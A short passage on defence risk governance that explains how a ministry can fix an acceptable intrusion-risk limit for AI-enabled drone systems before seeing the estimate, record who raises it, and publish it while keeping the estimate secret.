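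A defence ministry can make such a change visible by writing down the limit before it sees the estimate. Suppose the ministry accepts at most a 1% chance of a successful intrusion in a year of war. In the drone office's tree, the intrusion alone has a likelihood of 1.6%, so the office has to improve the station or ask for an exception. If an official raises the limit to 5% because the neighbour is also buying AI, the drones are no safer, but the file records who raised it and why. The ministry can publish the limit even if it keeps the estimate secret, so a parliament could debate the limit without learning about the station's weaknesses.
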